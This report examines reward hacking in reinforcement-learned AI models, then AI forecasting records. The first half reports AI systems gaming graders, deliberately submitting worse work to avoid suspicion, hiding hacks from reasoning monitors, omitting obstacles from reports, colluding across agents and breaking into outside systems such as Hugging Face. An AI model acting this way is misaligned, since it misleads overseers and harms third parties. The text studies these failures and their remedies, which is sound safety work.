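A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a strategy becomes 1% more common each time training rewards it, and seeking reward starts out 10,000 times rarer than a trick that works on only one kind of task. After 1,000 rounds on that kind of task, both have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still 10,000 times rarer. If developers instead spread the 1,000 rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick earns reward in only ten rounds and becomes about 10% more common. Reward-seeking earns reward in all 1,000 rounds and becomes about 21,000 times more common, which makes it nearly twice as common as any one of the tricks.

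*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model that behaves similarly. Enough variety in the training made reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start.

But sincerely trying to do what people intend also works on every kind of task. Variety helps that strategy just as much, so variety alone does not explain why training would favor reward-seeking. The difference has to come from tasks whose graders reward something people did not want, or from which strategy was more common at the start of training. Developers who add new kinds of task have reason to check each new grader carefully, since a single general strategy could exploit flaws in all the graders.

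### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers often read a model's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating, and sometimes this works very well. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But they also cite a report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where its reasoning did not mention one.

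RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning off at every possible point and making the model answer at once. Their measure is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the length of the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k word fragments, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and is zero when they are equal. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, CIR is close to zero.

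The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. In a second test, another model tried to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, with any direct statement of the answer removed. Training made the reasoning less useful for this on 17 kinds of puzzle.

On many of the puzzles, the model learned just as well when it answered without reasoning, so the written reasoning was unnecessary, and these results do not show that the model was hiding anything. The reasoning reliably became more important on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Problems that defeat human experts probably require written reasoning too, which makes the result less worrying for the hardest work. Yu and colleagues also found that two remedies helped. One was to give the model a few good worked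 solutions before RLVR, and the other was to add a reward for reasoning that influenced the answer and was clear enough for another model to follow.

Penalizing a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning misleading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

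If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. A person who read all the reasoning would still have found nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, but would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common when it was becoming more common. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

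### From failed tests to real incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. The model was presumably more capable than earlier ones, but its alignment was worse. OpenAI has not published the cause, so the case doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

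Other faults became known only after they had affected outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

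According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately helped one another on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the outside researchers as saying instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Much of the discussion on the message board was about tricking the scorer to pass supposedly impossible tasks. This is the same situation as in the faulty software test example,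 on a much larger scale.

The researchers inferred this motive from what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can be incomplete. But the agents used these messages to coordinate, so the messages are probably better evidence than one model's account of itself. The researchers also used AI agents in their investigation and acknowledged that these had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

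Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

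A model could learn this kind of recklessness without reasoning about its grader, because training rewards finishing a task but not stopping to check whether something is wrong.

The incidents at both companies happened in security tests, where developers had asked the models to break into something. A system that proves theorems would have fewer chances to do such damage. The incidents also don't show how often models behave like this, because the reports don't give the number of similar tests that passed without trouble. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones and find out how training produced the motives behind them.

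### How far developers can reduce the problem

Many researchers reply that such faults come from particular rewards, which developers can change. The Anthropic experiment of November 2025 supports this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This technique, called inoculation prompting, presumably works because the model no longer learns to do things it has been told not to do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that, partly because of such techniques, AI systems are far from certain to come to seek reward or similar goals. Højmark and colleagues are more cautious, and cite later work in which inoculation still led to some undesirable behaviour.

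Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of tests it had not trained for, including some for reward hacking and deception. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on an open model with 20 billion parameters but found much weaker effects on other models. They suggest that their training examples may not have been good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

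Recent releases give some support to the optimistic view. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

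Such scores are difficult to use as evidence because a reward-seeking model does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, so it should do well on alignment tests whenever it recognizes them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its improvement may be real, but the tests cannot fully separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests.

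Better security would limit the damage but would not change what models try to do. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

### Whether stronger reasoning raises the risk

The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which introduces eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model working in sales could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the scoring program checked only the format of the answers and invented a summary of the missing article.

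The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that had been further trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The second model cheated more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so if the first model cheated in 20% of cases, a 32% increase would raise the rate to about 26%, and a 170% increase would raise it to 54%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the writing of reasoning models. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others, probably because the models had trained largely on programming and mathematics.

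Some of this increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater tendency to, since the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to have the chance. Either way, developers face more cheating from the models with reasoning training.

Letting a trained model think for longer had a much smaller effect. All six models compared cheated more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated as much or more with no written reasoning. So the training that produces reasoning seems to affect cheating more than the amount of reasoning a model does before it acts.

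Such behaviour can also arise without reasoning training. In the experiments on minor cheating, training by imitation was enough to make serious cheating more common in GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both older models without built-in reasoning. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, which suggests that a more capable model may learn a broader lesson from the same examples.

Reasoning models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Of the models Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 cheated most and the two Claude models least. Giving a model a way to report that it could not do the task, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Most of these models are from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but newer models do not always cheat less. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026, METR detected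 more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

If a reward matches exactly what people want, a better reasoner has nothing to gain by cheating. The match is nearly exact in Go, where the reward is for winning, and in formal proof, where Lean rejects false steps. In programming, office work and research, graders make mistakes, and a stronger reasoner is better at finding and exploiting them. Weaker agents might have been just as determined to discover how the scorer worked, but they probably could not have broken into Hugging Face.

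## Forecasts and how they have turned out

Most forecasters expected AI to improve at mathematics and programming much more slowly than it did. Their record matters because nobody can yet test whether AI will surpass the best experts in every field, so claims about that still depend on forecasts.

### Predictions that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected answers to 172 questions from 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the 38 questions whose outcomes were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for four of the AI questions. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

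| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

One surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But faster progress in language models probably drove all four, so the errors were more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

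The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

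Later forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with the actual results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, as 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

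Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading low scores. Going from 2% to 4% looks like a gain of two points, but it may be the first of several doublings. Starting from 2%, someone who expects two more points each period will predict 12% after five periods, while a score that keeps doubling will reach 64%.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one benchmark on which their forecasts were too high. The miss may mean little, because 87% of the benchmark's problems had each been solved by at least one model. Todd says that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

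The largest error was about open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

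LEAP's experts did somewhat better in 2025, when the question also counted substantial help from AI. On average, they gave it a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. They disagreed widely about 2040, with the most confident quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and the least confident quarter at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

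### Barnett's bet on mathematics

In his February 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated a roughly 3 in 5 chance that an AI system would outperform top mathematicians at autonomously proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027. To pass his test, the system must prove or disprove arbitrary statements within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. Barnett thought AI mathematics resembled Go in the years just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

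The 2026 proofs support this prediction but do not settle it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks with Alpöge's guidance, so it meets neither the time limit nor the autonomy condition. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm seems to meet both. But Barnett's test measures a success rate, which cannot be calculated from a handful of published successes.

The *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark comes closer, because it includes failures and allows no human help. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, with at most 72 hours for each. That rate is low, but a mathematician with 30 days for each conjecture might well settle none, since specialists had already failed at all of them. That also makes the sample unfair to people. First Proof is fairer because its problems come from current research, and the best AI system there solved about six out of ten. The mathematicians who set those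 problems could presumably do better on the ones they wrote, but one person would struggle to prove results in so many different areas, and Barnett's test compares the system with individuals.

Today's systems may therefore already pass, mainly because they know more mathematics than any one person. To find out, somebody would have to choose a fair way to sample "arbitrary" statements, then give the same ones to leading mathematicians and to an AI system. The result would depend heavily on the sample, because statements from one narrow speciality would favour the best mathematician in that field, while statements from all of mathematics would favour the AI system.

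Barnett also predicted that AI would improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. He expected AI companies to struggle to build agents that reliably operate ordinary office software, and he expected that models would not automate all of AI research within a few years. So far he has been mostly right. None of the models that Epoch tested on its own staff's work met its standard for employees, and human examiners rejected both AI-written research papers in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

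Barnett's main example was professional video editing, where good judgement is hard to write down and feedback is slow. The video that Claude Fable 5.2 made for Mollick is some evidence against him, but making one impressive video is much easier than meeting a client's detailed requirements every week. This forecast is also harder to prove wrong than his forecast about theorems, because he didn't say how large the lag would be, and almost any gap between mathematics and office work would count in his favour.

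### What researchers and expert panels expect

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, first run in 2016, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences forecast future milestones. The autumn 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. Their combined answers gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

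The survey asked other participants when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Perhaps participants imagined a laboratory result when they read "task" and a working nurse or plumber when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, the dates depend too much on the wording to be precise estimates.

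The headline dates also depend on the statistical methods used. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each participant gives three dates and probabilities, and analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 10%, 10% and 90%, the mean is about 37% and the median is 10%. Neither figure shows what any of the three thinks of the others' reasons.

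LEAP has newer results. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, but does not include a response rate. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

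- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

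News reports tend to give the year 2050 but omit the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If there is a 20% chance that it won't, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the published figures puts that at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

The definition differs from the standard of outperforming the best expert. A system could prove theorems better than any mathematician and still not meet the definition because it was poor at accountancy. It could also meet the definition while the top tenth of professionals remained better at their own work. The 2050 date is therefore mainly a forecast about breadth and cost.

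The survey also came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and AI was already improving faster than the panel expected. When the survey began, METR estimated that the longest tasks a model could finish 80% of the time were 1.5 hours long, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

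One of LEAP's earlier questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that the Institute had reported this as a 23% probability, and the Institute changed its wording. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the rapid scenario could give that answer while believing that rapid progress would not happen.

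Other groups give much earlier dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They probably know less about AI than LEAP's computer scientists do, though the researchers' record of forecasts about mathematics shows that technical knowledge does not ensure a good forecast.

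### Hassabis, Legg and the 1911 test

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, predicted AGI within two to three years, which means about 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just high scores on narrow tests. Earlier in 2026 he had estimated three to five years. The middle of his range fell by a year and a half, from four years to two and a half, but the passage of time accounts for up to ten months of that drop.

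Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg has used this term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is a lower standard than reasoning better than the best experts, since a typical person cannot do research mathematics or diagnose a rare disease.

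Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a different version, in which a system limited to the science of 1901 has to produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity.

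The later cut-off makes the problem easier in one respect. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which became a starting point for general relativity. The system would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how. Physicists could easily check its answer against Einstein's equations and against a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century but could not fully explain.

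A fair version of the test would be difficult to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally use for training, and a single modern textbook in the training data would invalidate the result. The people running the test also know that there is a theory to find, and could easily hint at it. If a system passed a fair version, that would be excellent evidence that AI can find a new theory without copying one. Failing would not show that the system falls short of human cognition, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed.

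### The case for expecting less

In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that language models cannot make discoveries like general relativity. He wrote that they can generalize from data and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the leap to new axioms. Einstein had very few observations that pointed to general relativity, so he could not have found it by spotting a pattern in data. He could not have deduced it either, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concluded that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of an explanation, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step.

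The proofs of autumn 2026 are consistent with Zahavy's view, because they work within accepted axioms and he had already conceded that a model could plausibly do the deductive part of Einstein's work if given the assumptions. But he argues more convincingly about how Einstein did not find the theory than about what a model cannot do. A system might propose thousands of sets of axioms, work out their consequences and discard those that contradict known facts. This search could fail because there are too many possibilities, but Zahavy would need to show that it must fail. He also thinks that models with a realistic internal simulation of the physical world could close the gap, so his doubts are about language models rather than AI in general.

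Events can disprove Zahavy's forecast but can hardly confirm it, because he gives no date. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting and persuasion is easier to test, and the part about persuasion already looks doubtful. The strongest sceptical forecast with dates is LEAP's, which defines AGI clearly, comes from many people, and implies about a 40% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2065. But many of the same panelists badly underestimated AI's progress on tasks that a program can check, and they made this forecast before the autumn's results. It may still prove right, because the hard part of the definition is reliable work in every occupation, where progress has been slower.

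### Interests, definitions and selective scoring

AI company leaders may gain from predicting short timelines, which can attract investors and staff. The State of AI Report, whose 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027", comes from Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital. A commercial interest does not make a forecast wrong, and Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. What they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

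Optimistic forecasts do worse under stricter scoring. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would treat it as nearly right.

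Unlike benchmark questions, "AGI 2027" has no definite answer, because the State of AI Report does not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Whoever scores the prediction at the end of 2027 could choose Legg's standard, which a system might meet, or LEAP's, which is much harder. The report does publish its own failures, judging that two of its previous ten predictions had come true, five had partly come true and three had failed.

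Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they react to the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that forecasters mostly moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and considered none especially reliable.

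Selective memory also makes forecasters harder to judge. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". That one success is little reason to trust Schmidt more, because among hundreds of people making bold predictions, a few will be right by luck. Scoring a forecaster fairly requires counting all of their forecasts, written down in advance.

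Even a complete record would cover some subjects more than others. People write scorable forecasts mainly about tests with clear answers, and those are the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about mathematics and programming, so they are a good reason to expect further surprises there, but a much weaker reason to think current forecasts for law, medicine or philosophy are too low.
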